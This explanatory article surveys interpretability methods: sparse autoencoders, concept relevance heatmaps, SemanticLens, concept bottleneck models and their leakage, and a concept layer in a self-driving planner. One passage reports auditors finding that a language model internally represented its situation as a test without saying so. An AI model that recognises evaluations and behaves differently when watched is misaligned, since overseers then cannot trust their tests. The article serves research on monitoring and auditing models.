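A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a small additional network that turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of learned directions, $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$. The standard loss has two parts:

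$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients. In the example, the autoencoder can rebuild the activation (1, 0) from one part wheels, or from two parts wheels, one part fur and one part lettering, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first solution and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the simpler one. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

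Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders on language models, and at a much larger scale than CRAFT. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 73,728 directions for a single layer.

### Where the concept is, and which images show it

A direction or a neuron is only a list of numbers until someone sees what it responds to. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, links it back to the image. It extends an older method that passes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

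$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j .$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to that neuron, and $z_j$ is the sum of all its contributions. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. CRP adds a filter at a chosen layer that passes back only the relevance of selected neurons, so the final heatmap shows one concept instead of all of them overlaid. In a photograph of a dog, one heatmap covers the fur and another the eyes. The fur heatmap has the larger total, which means that fur contributed more to the answer "dog".

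Achtibat and colleagues also choose example images by relevance. Researchers usually show the images that activate a neuron most, but a neuron can be highly active without affecting the answer. In a network that recognised safes partly by a watermark, the images that most activated certain filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image) suggested that the filters detected white strokes. The images in which these filters most affected the answer suggested that they detected written characters.

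The researchers then switched off the 20 filters that contributed most in the watermark's area, one after another. The network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. One of the filters also helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers by their watermarks. Because it was sensitive to thin white lines, the same filter also helped detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it to remove the shortcut could harm these legitimate uses.

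In a user study, participants judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With CRP, they were correct in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, they were correct in 74.9% and 52.6%. However, they rated CRP's explanations as the least clear of the five methods. Participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would notice an unexpected one.

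### SemanticLens: a searchable inventory

With CRP, a person has to look at the examples and name each concept, which takes too long for a network with thousands of neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates the naming with a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, and is trained so that the vector for a photograph is close to the vector for a matching description.

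For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. CLIP turns the crops into vectors, and their average becomes the neuron's entry in the inventory. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 crops were enough for a stable average. CRP also scores how much the neuron contributed to each prediction, so every entry is linked to example images and to the classes that depend on the neuron.

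A developer can then search the network by typing a word, such as "watermark". SemanticLens turns the word into a vector and ranks neurons by their cosine similarity to it, minus their similarity to an empty text. To name neurons in bulk, it compares each one with a list of labels and assigns the best match, or none if no label fits better than the empty text. A search can also show that a concept is missing, as when no neuron in the ImageNet network ResNet50v2 matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford.

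Somebody has to write the list of labels, and so still has to guess in advance, to some extent, which concepts the network learned. But neurons that match no label stay in the inventory, where a person can examine them. Dreyer and colleagues examined the unlabelled neurons that mattered to the class "ox". The example images for these neurons showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, who often appear in the training photographs ploughing with oxen.

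Tests with generated pictures that contained no ox confirmed the finding. A palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone had little effect. When all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers in more than half of the pictures. An audit of 26 other classes found irrelevant concepts in every one. For example, snow contributed to "shovel", and a neuron for dark-skinned people contributed to "steel drum".

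### The melanoma audit and the aeroplane

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a melanoma classifier, using a version of CLIP trained on skin images. They wrote one list of concepts that a dermatologist would accept, based on the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), and another of known distractions. The classifier had neurons for several legitimate signs, including irregular streaks and a blue-white veil, but also for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma". This is the more dangerous direction, because a plaster next to a melanoma could cause the classifier to miss it. Rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

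The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they deleted the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer, that they had linked to distractions. In the second, they removed affected training images and retrained the network with plasters, rulers and red tints pasted in at random. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean images. When the researchers added the distractions to the test images, retraining had made the network much less sensitive to them, but deletion had barely helped. After deletion, a red tint still lowered accuracy on harmless cases by more than 20 percentage points.

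So the inventory had revealed a real fault but missed part of its cause. The remaining 472 neurons evidently still carried enough of the effect of red skin to change the diagnosis. Anyone who checked only the labels and the accuracy on clean images would have concluded that deletion had worked.

Dreyer and colleagues compare neural networks with aircraft. Engineers build an aeroplane from parts with known functions, such as wings and wheels, which makes it easier to validate the safety of the whole. A neural network comes out of training without any description of its parts. They propose to close this "trust gap" by describing and checking the parts after training.

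An inventory of labelled neurons brings a network closer to something an assessor can inspect. But an aircraft engineer specifies a wheel's function before building it and can predict what happens if it fails, whereas a neuron's function is inferred from a few dozen images. Some neurons have several functions, and two with the same label may have different ones. For example, CLIP represents the stripes of a zebra and a striped fish similarly, but a network that distinguishes the animals may process them very differently.

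### Do two searches find the same concepts?

If a discovered concept belongs to the network, a second search should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 directions, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a set is a useful way of dividing up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

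Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reached a more favourable result with 96 autoencoders for a layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 directions. They counted a direction as found again if another run contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a direction was found again in about 75% of the other runs, but many were found in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so the gap between 30% and 75% does not mean that the method has improved.

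Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable directions from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable directions did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable directions tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Individually they differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activations in every run. The factorisation of crops 3 and 4 has the same ambiguity.

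A developer can therefore repeat the search and keep the directions that recur. The drawback for safety is that the damage is averaged over ordinary text, so a direction that matters in only one case in ten thousand would look unimportant.

### Known answers and random directions

Two runs can also agree on something false. To test for this, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, meaning their squared error was 29% of the error from always predicting the average. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common, so they would have missed a rare shortcut.

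Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same gap between good reconstruction and good concepts in larger, more realistic artificial data. They regard such data as a minimum test, because a method that fails when the concepts really are directions is unlikely to work on a real language model.

Nobody knows the true list of concepts that a real model has learned, so researchers rely on indirect measures. In one automatic measure, a language model reads texts that activate a direction and names it, and a second language model uses the name to predict which other texts will activate the direction. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they froze part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to those values. The names scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders and 0.87 for the partly random ones. On a test of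 whether editing a direction changes the intended fact without changing others, the scores were 0.72 and 0.73.

A label can thus predict well when a direction is active even if the language model itself does not use that direction. The partly random versions still learned something during training, which weakens the comparison slightly, but a high naming score does not prove that the search succeeded.

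The measures also need testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. He thinks two of them should not be used at all because, under some settings, they gave lower scores to autoencoders that had trained longer. Automatic naming was fairly repeatable. On the autoencoder he tested, a difference of more than 0.016 between two scores was unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, the advantage of 0.90 over 0.87 is probably real, but small. Most of the measures could not reliably rank autoencoders of similar design.

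It is harder to say how much of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. The trained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues explained about 85% of the variance in real activations, and the partly random ones explained 79%. These figures don't measure the effect on decisions, so the missing 15% may be noise or may contain the signal that decides a difficult case. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's predictions suffered. For a medical classifier, the equivalent would be to count the diagnoses that change.

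### From activations to sentences

Some leading research teams have moved away from trying to list everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems it could solve directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at the AI company Anthropic. For years the team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. It now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

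One of Anthropic's newer methods translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation vector in text and the other to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. This works like a sparse autoencoder, but with a paragraph of text instead of a list of coefficients, so it finds and names concepts in one step. A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported preliminary results for a version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

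Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the written descriptions to look for hidden problems. Some descriptions indicated that the model internally represented its situation as a test, although its output did not mention this. Nobody had to supply "being tested" as a concept in advance, which is the same advantage that ACE had with basketball jerseys.

Training rewards a description for helping a second model rebuild the activations, but does not directly reward it for being true or even readable. A fluent paragraph could give the second model enough information and still include a false statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that monitor activations directly.

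## Models built to decide through concepts

TCAV and the discovery methods look for concepts in a network that nobody trained to use them. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), developers build the concepts in. One layer contains a single number for each named concept, and the model computes its answer from those numbers alone. For an input $x$, an encoder $g$ predicts the concept scores, and a second function $f$ turns the scores into the answer:

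$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Similar models for faces and animals date from 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of a network so that it has one unit per concept, and training each unit to predict its concept. Somebody has to label the concepts in every training image, but not in the images the finished model receives.

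### Three ways to train the two parts

Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the correct answers, using the true concepts as input to $f$. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over all training examples,

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big).$$

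The task loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer, each $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in one concept, and $\lambda$ weights the concept losses. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network. A very large $\lambda$ gives the same result as sequential training.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on two tasks. The models graded the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3 on X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also identified 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

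| Model | Knee grading error (root mean square) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds but not on knee X-rays. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to grade them. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network.

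The bottleneck models also recognised the concepts better, getting 3% of the concept labels wrong. When Koh and colleagues instead trained linear classifiers on the activations of an ordinary bird-classification network, as TCAV does, the classifiers got 9% wrong.

### Correcting a concept

A person can change a concept score and let the model recompute its answer, which researchers call an intervention. Take a simplified knee model with two concepts:

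$$\text{grade} = 0.2 + 1.0 \times \text{bone spur} + 1.5 \times \text{narrowed joint}.$$

The encoder outputs 0.9 for the bone spur and 0.2 for the narrowed joint, so the grade is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.4. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.5. Users can also change scores this way to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the spur.

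Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Unlike a real doctor's corrections, these were always right. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, because it trains $f$ on true concept values.

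However, the error of one joint model with a small $\lambda$ rose slightly when the model received the true value of every concept, so its final part must have learned to use the scores for something other than what their names suggest. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists unpredictable interventions among five main faults of bottlenecks trained on concept labels. It cites a large study in which correcting some sets of concepts easily repaired a wrong answer and correcting others did not.

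### Avoiding hand labels and lost accuracy

Labelling 112 concepts in thousands of photographs is expensive, so later designs obtain the concepts in other ways. A post-hoc concept bottleneck takes an existing network and builds the concept layer from concept activation vectors, which require only some example images per concept. A label-free bottleneck uses a language model to list concepts for each class and CLIP to estimate how well each concept fits each image. The language model generates the list without access to the images, however, so the list may include concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch", which appeared in one list for skin lesions.

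Concept embedding models address the loss of accuracy. For each concept $i$, the network computes one vector for "present", $p_i$, and one for "absent", $a_i$, and mixes them into a vector $m_i$ according to the concept score $\hat{c}_i$:

$$m_i = a_i + \hat{c}_i\,(p_i - a_i).$$

The final part of the model receives the mixed vectors instead of the scores. A doctor who sets a score to 1 selects the "present" vector. During training, the developers randomly replace some scores with the true values, so the model learns to respond to corrections.

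Concept embedding models come close to ordinary networks in accuracy. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested one that matched an ordinary network on birds, at 73%, and trailed it by 2 and 8 points on two other image collections. But the model computes each concept's vector anew for every image, and the vector can hold much more than whether that concept is present. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, conclude that this extra information is the main source of the accuracy.

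### A bottleneck made from a network's own concepts

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, start with the concepts that an ordinary network has already learned. They expect such concepts to be visible in the images and useful for the task. Their pipeline, M-CBM, has four steps:

1. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard directions that are rarely active and hardly affect its predictions.
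2. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, names each remaining direction. It receives ten images that strongly activate the direction, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not. The instructions forbid class names, so "melanoma" cannot become a concept. The researchers then merge nearly identical names.
3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
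4. The researchers train a new concept layer on these labels, on top of the unchanged network. They then train a linear classifier that computes the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

De Santis and colleagues treat a name as only a hypothesis about what a direction represents. Labelling images again for that name and training a new layer on the labels ties the score to the word more closely than the autoencoder's number does. The finished bottleneck is a new model, so its explanations apply to its own answers and not to those of the original network.

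An explanation with hundreds of small contributions would not be useful, so the researchers compare models at the same level of conciseness. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight for the class. They measure conciseness as the smallest number of concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs, averaged over images and classes.

In one photograph of a melanoma, irregular dark blotches contributed 5.0 to the correct diagnosis. The absence of uniform brown colour contributed 1.03, a blue-white veil 0.76, and clusters of dots and globules 0.75. Everything else contributed about 0.03 in total. The three largest contributions make up 90% of the total and the four largest more than 99%, so the count for this diagnosis is 4.

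With an average of five contributing concepts, the accuracies were:

| Images | Concepts | Original network | M-CBM | Best rival bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

M-CBM clearly beats earlier bottlenecks, but it still loses almost 7 points on skin lesions, the only medical task of the three.

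The explanations can expose individual mistakes. In one skin image, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and classified the image as basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. Setting that concept's score to zero produced the correct class.

The concept layer's general accuracy at detecting concepts is harder to judge. Given one skin image that GPT-4.1 had labelled as showing a concept and one it had labelled as lacking it, the layer ranked the two correctly 81% of the time on average, and 67% of the time for the worst tenth of the concepts. GPT-4.1's labels are also imperfect. They agreed with human labels for bird concepts only 69% of the time, partly because the human labels contain many errors. ImageNet accuracy fell to 56.8% when an open-source model replaced GPT-4.1.

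### How the answer leaks through the scores

Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and a model's only concept is "red wing". The concept cannot separate the species. But if the encoder always outputs 0.90 for one and 0.99 for the other, the final layer can tell them apart perfectly with a threshold of 0.95. The explanation for both birds is "red wing", which is correct, but information about the species has leaked through a score that should not contain it. Rounding both scores to 1 removes this information.

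Joint training encourages this behaviour. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a score of 0.90 for a red wing gives a loss of 0.105 and a score of 0.99 gives 0.010. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds, so the lower score would add only about 0.001 to the total loss. Guessing between two species gives a loss of 0.69, and the leak removes nearly all of it.

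Leakage can make it dangerous to correct a concept. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts capture. If the encoder detects hints of spread in the image, training can encode this information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also overwrite the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for no medical reason.

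A model can be accurate even when its concepts are irrelevant. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes tests on artificial data in which the concepts had no connection to the answer. Models with unrounded concept scores were still highly accurate. Rounding the scores reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with irrelevant concepts.

In a similar test, De Santis and colleagues replaced all concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before labelling the images. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, still came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per answer. It assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. A concept that appears only in images of one species practically identifies that species.

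M-CBM labels concepts without regard to class. Its real concepts beat random phrases when three to five concepts contributed to an answer, but not when ten or more did. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the network's activations, and with enough different sums the final layer can recover the activations, whatever the concepts are called. Earlier studies found that this becomes possible when there are about half as many concepts as activations. The bird model has 278 concepts and 512 activations, which is slightly more than half. Allowing only a few concepts per answer limits the problem, but even then the random phrases did much better than chance.

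### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because it usually doesn't visibly reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict "male".

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the answer $y$ than the true concept $c_i$ does. In the form that Alshami and colleagues use, the score is

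$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\; I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\big)}{H(y)}.$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the part of it that knowing the concept removes. If the two red-winged species are equally common, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true concept removes none of this uncertainty and the unrounded score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1. Rounding the score reduces the leakage to 0. A companion metric measures how much one predicted concept reveals about another beyond what the true concepts reveal about each other.

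A low score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an ECBM. But the ECBM predicts the answer directly from the image, so it need not pass information through the concepts. The information is also hard to estimate when each concept is a long vector. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier used for the estimate, and tested the measure mainly on artificial data.

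A simpler check uses accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor with the true concepts. Another check is to supply the true concepts and see whether accuracy falls. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version of this check and also shuffles the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. It concludes that a label-free bottleneck leaks strongly. Developers can also use leakage as a warning. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that if unrounded scores predict the answer better than rounded ones, the list of concepts may not suit the task.

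### What the cures cost

The most direct cure is to round every score to 0 or 1. Alshami and colleagues compared three models with rounded ("hard") scores and three with unrounded ("soft") representations. The hard models leaked almost nothing, but their accuracy varied greatly:

| Images | Hard | Soft | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects with labelled parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
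| PartImageNet (objects with labelled parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Rounding barely reduced accuracy on birds, where the many concepts are enough to tell most species apart. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. Roughly 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy on PartImageNet are therefore leakage, as Kalampalikis and colleagues define it.

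*Promises and Pitfalls* traces the problems it observed to soft scores and warns only that hard scores may leak too. Sinha and Zhang's survey, however, cites it for the finding that hard scores leak more than soft ones. Measurements by Alshami and colleagues also contradict that claim.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a less blunt way to limit leakage, which is to penalize what the scores reveal about the image while preserving what they reveal about the answer. It reports less leakage and higher accuracy on three datasets, including the bird dataset. This is encouraging for tasks with a good list of concepts, but a penalty cannot make 40 concepts distinguish 158 classes if the concepts' true values do not.

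*Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a tree, so that each answer depends only on the concepts along one path. According to its analysis, random concepts can still separate the classes, but a tree with $m$ branching points needs about $m$ times as many of them as a single layer. Kalampalikis and colleagues let developers specify which concepts may influence which classes. In their clothing example, only the concept "tops" can influence the class "T-shirt". Since "tops" also covers pullovers and shirts, it can't identify a T-shirt by itself, so developers can add a side channel, a direct path from the image to the answer, and limit how much the model relies on it. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel makes it impossible to correct one concept cleanly, because the direct path may carry the same concept.

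*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In an experiment with only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed activations was right 73.3% of the time.

Some leaky models barely improve when their concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a second task loss, computed after all the model's concepts have been set to their true values. With this loss, the leaky model improved with corrections, and for each species it shared on average 4.3 of its five largest weights with the model without leakage. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting values shared an average of 4.5.

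This is a good argument for a doctor who wants an accurate assistant they can correct. It is weaker for an assessor, because the extra 26 points come from unnamed activations, and in a skin classifier one of these could respond to rulers in the images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. That is true, but people choose a bottleneck to reduce such problems.

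### Concepts from the wrong part of the image

A score can also be correct for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, a 2021 paper on the same knee and bird tasks, examined heatmaps for individual concepts. According to Sinha and Zhang, the maps covered the background as well as the concept. They also describe a later study in which models still gave a value for a concept after researchers hid the part of the image that contained it.

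Alshami and colleagues measured the share of each concept's heatmap that fell inside the region people had marked for that concept. With Grad-CAM, the averages were 26–40% for birds, 11–17% for PartImageNet and 6–7% for Pascal-Part. Another heatmap method gave 53–68% for birds, so the choice of heatmap method explains part of the low scores.

A more convincing test avoids heatmaps and uses artificial bird images in which one attribute replaces another, such as a different wing colour. The six models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, and correctly reported the old one as absent 50–61% of the time. On ordinary photographs, five of the six had predicted concepts with 95% or 96% accuracy.

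The way people labelled the birds may explain this gap. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so a crow counts as having black wings even if its wings are hidden. An encoder can do well on such labels by recognising the species and reproducing that species' concepts. The explanation is then backwards, because the model inferred the black wings after recognising a crow. Alshami and colleagues also suspect that the models memorised the concepts for each species in this way.

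Bottlenecks can still reduce a model's reliance on the background. Koh and colleagues placed each bird species on its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training.

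### Correct answers from wrong concepts

A model can attach the wrong meaning to its concepts even without leakage. This is a particular risk when developers write the rule $f$ themselves and train the encoder only on final answers, as they often do in neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with logic.

Suppose a model is given two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The developers supply the rule for adding digits but don't label the digits. If the model's encoder misreads every digit as the next one, and 9 as 0, the model will still get every answer right. Each misreading changes a digit from even to odd or from odd to even, and the two changes cancel out. For example, 3 + 4 becomes 4 + 5, and the sum is still odd.

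*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Rounding the concept scores does not help, because the wrong scores can already be exactly 0 or 1. In a driving example from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), models can confuse "pedestrian" with "red light". Both are reasons to stop, so the confusion causes no errors until the difference matters. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), shortcuts can also corrupt the explanations of concept bottleneck models and those that TCAV extracts from ordinary networks.

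More answers of the same kind do not solve the problem, since the wrong concepts fit them perfectly. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes adding one labelled image per concept. One labelled picture of a 3 is enough to rule out reading a 3 as a 4. Medical concepts would probably need many more examples, because a single photograph of an irregular border also shows a particular size, colour and skin tone.

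### How far "faithful by design" goes

Supporters of built-in explanations value bottlenecks because the explanation is part of the computation. The architecture guarantees that two photographs with the same concept scores receive the same answer, which TCAV and heatmaps cannot guarantee. When $f$ is linear, an assessor can read every weight and calculate exactly how a correction will change the output. If the weight of the concept "ruler" is zero, the ruler score cannot affect the diagnosis. Side channels break the guarantee, and concept embeddings weaken it because their vectors can differ between two photographs with identical scores.

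The guarantee covers only the calculation from the scores onward. The encoder that produces the scores is still a neural network with rules that nobody wrote, and a ruler in the photograph could raise its score for "irregular border". The explanation "melanoma, because of an irregular border" would then report the calculation correctly but be wrong about the mole. Setting the weight for "ruler" to zero would not prevent this. Sinha and Zhang also describe attacks that alter an image so that a concept disappears from the explanation while the answer stays the same. They compared ten bottleneck designs on six desirable properties, including resistance to leakage and to such attacks, and none had all six.

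An assessor therefore has to distinguish between two claims. The claim that the score for irregular border raised the melanoma score by 1.2 follows from the architecture, but the claim that the irregular border itself raised it also requires evidence that the border score responds to irregular borders and to little else. A bottleneck makes it easier to plan how to gather this evidence, because developers can test each named concept separately, for example by changing only that concept in an image. But De Santis and colleagues write that there is still no systematic way to establish whether a model has learned its concepts as intended or relies on misleading correlations.

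## A concept layer in a self-driving car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is a concept bottleneck for the software that chooses a self-driving car's path. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), a team from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, first described it in the preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026. CW-Net ran in a real car with a safety driver at the wheel. Most earlier research on explaining self-driving systems was limited to simulation, according to Motional's own account of the project, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026).

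### From scene to trajectory

The planner is the component that decides where the car should go next. Other software first processes the data from the cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) to detect vehicles, people and obstacles. The planner then works in four steps:

1. It generates a set of candidate trajectories, which are possible paths for the next few seconds.
2. It encodes the scene and each candidate as a list of numbers, $z$.
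3. Its last layer, $R$, turns each $z$ into a reward.
4. It chooses the candidate with the highest reward.

CW-Net changes only the third step. The researchers remove $R$ and put two parts in its place. The first is a concept classifier, $C$, which turns $z$ into scores for named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer, $R'$, which receives only those scores:

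$$\text{reward} = R(z) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{reward} = R'(C(z)).$$

The rest of the planner stays frozen. For the *Nature* version, the team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions.

A made-up example shows how a concept can stop the car. Suppose there are three concepts and $R'$ is a simple weighted sum:

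$$\text{reward} = 2 \times \text{moving forward} - 3 \times \text{approaching stopped vehicle} - 4 \times \text{close to cyclist}.$$

| Candidate | Moving forward | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Slow down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

The planner stops the car. If the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" in the first row were 0.05, driving on would earn 1.65 and the car would continue. The score therefore caused the stop, and would have done so even if the road ahead had been empty.

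As in other bottlenecks, this guarantee covers only the calculation from the concept scores onward. A written explanation from a separate language model would lack even this guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the modified planner, not to the one it imitates. Tomov reports a difference of less than 1% in driving performance between CW-Net and leading planners, so the concept layer has little effect on average performance. But similar averages don't establish that the modified planner makes the same choice as the original in every scene, and a rare disagreement could matter more for safety than average performance.

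### Three unexpected stops

Accounts of where the car drove appear to conflict. MIT News mentions only a private track, while Tomov adds public roads around Las Vegas. According to the preprint, all three road tests took place on a closed course or private lot. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which summarises the *Nature* article, reports that a person drove the car manually for the public-road recordings. These recordings are therefore not evidence of how CW-Net drives in traffic.

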